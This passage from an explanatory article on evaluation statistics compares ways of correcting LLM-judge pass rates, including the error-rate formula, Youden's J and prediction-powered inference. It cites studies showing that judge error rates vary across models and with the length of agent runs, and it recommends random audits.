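Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula and give confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both error rates. Their example is a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. Without the correction, this judge's pass rate is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for models that are right more often than that.

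The denominator, known as Youden's J, is close to 0 when a judge can barely tell success from failure, so dividing by it magnifies sampling error. The table applies each method to the worked audit, treating the agents' claims and the state check as judges' verdicts.

| Method | Standard error with claims | Standard error with the state check |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
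| Prediction-powered inference | 3.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Tuned version | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Correction by error rates | 12.9 points | 2.1 points |

The order in the last three rows holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than correction by error rates. They also prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

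Using a judge with the error-rate formula may not work better than using the same labels for a plain audit. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on the audit. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which suggests that whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

The argument for the error-rate formula is that its labels may be reusable. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, a team can measure those rates once and apply them to models with very different success rates. Prediction-powered inference would generally be biased if it reused labels this way, because the average gap between verdict and outcome changes with the success rate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a judge's error rates stay the same across models.

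A judge's error rates can differ a lot between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

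Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 14.9-point lead was much too large. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treating a clear difference between the values as a warning against using shared error rates. But shared error rates can mislead even without a clear difference. On mathematics questions, the models' J values were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost equal.

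For agents, run length is one likely reason for such differences. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ in other ways, but a shared correction would be inaccurate either way.

Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of successes and 80% of failures in the sample used to measure its error rates. An agent with longer runs succeeds 60% of the time, but the judge recognises only 40% of those successes, while still labelling 80% of the failures correctly. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32% of the runs, and the correction formula gives an estimated success rate of (0.32 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 20%. For an equally successful agent with typical runs, the estimate would be the correct 60%. The leaderboard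 would therefore rank the two agents by something related to the length of their runs.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Correcting for the judge's errors with the same error rates for every agent never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, and the estimate for the worst-affected agent was off by 24.5 points on average. With a random audit that covered every agent, the largest average error was below 0.3 points. They built the simulation to contain this problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

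A version of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead measures the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this minimum covered only 21% of an agent's runs on average, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80%. They recommend a random audit as the default whenever a team can pay for one.
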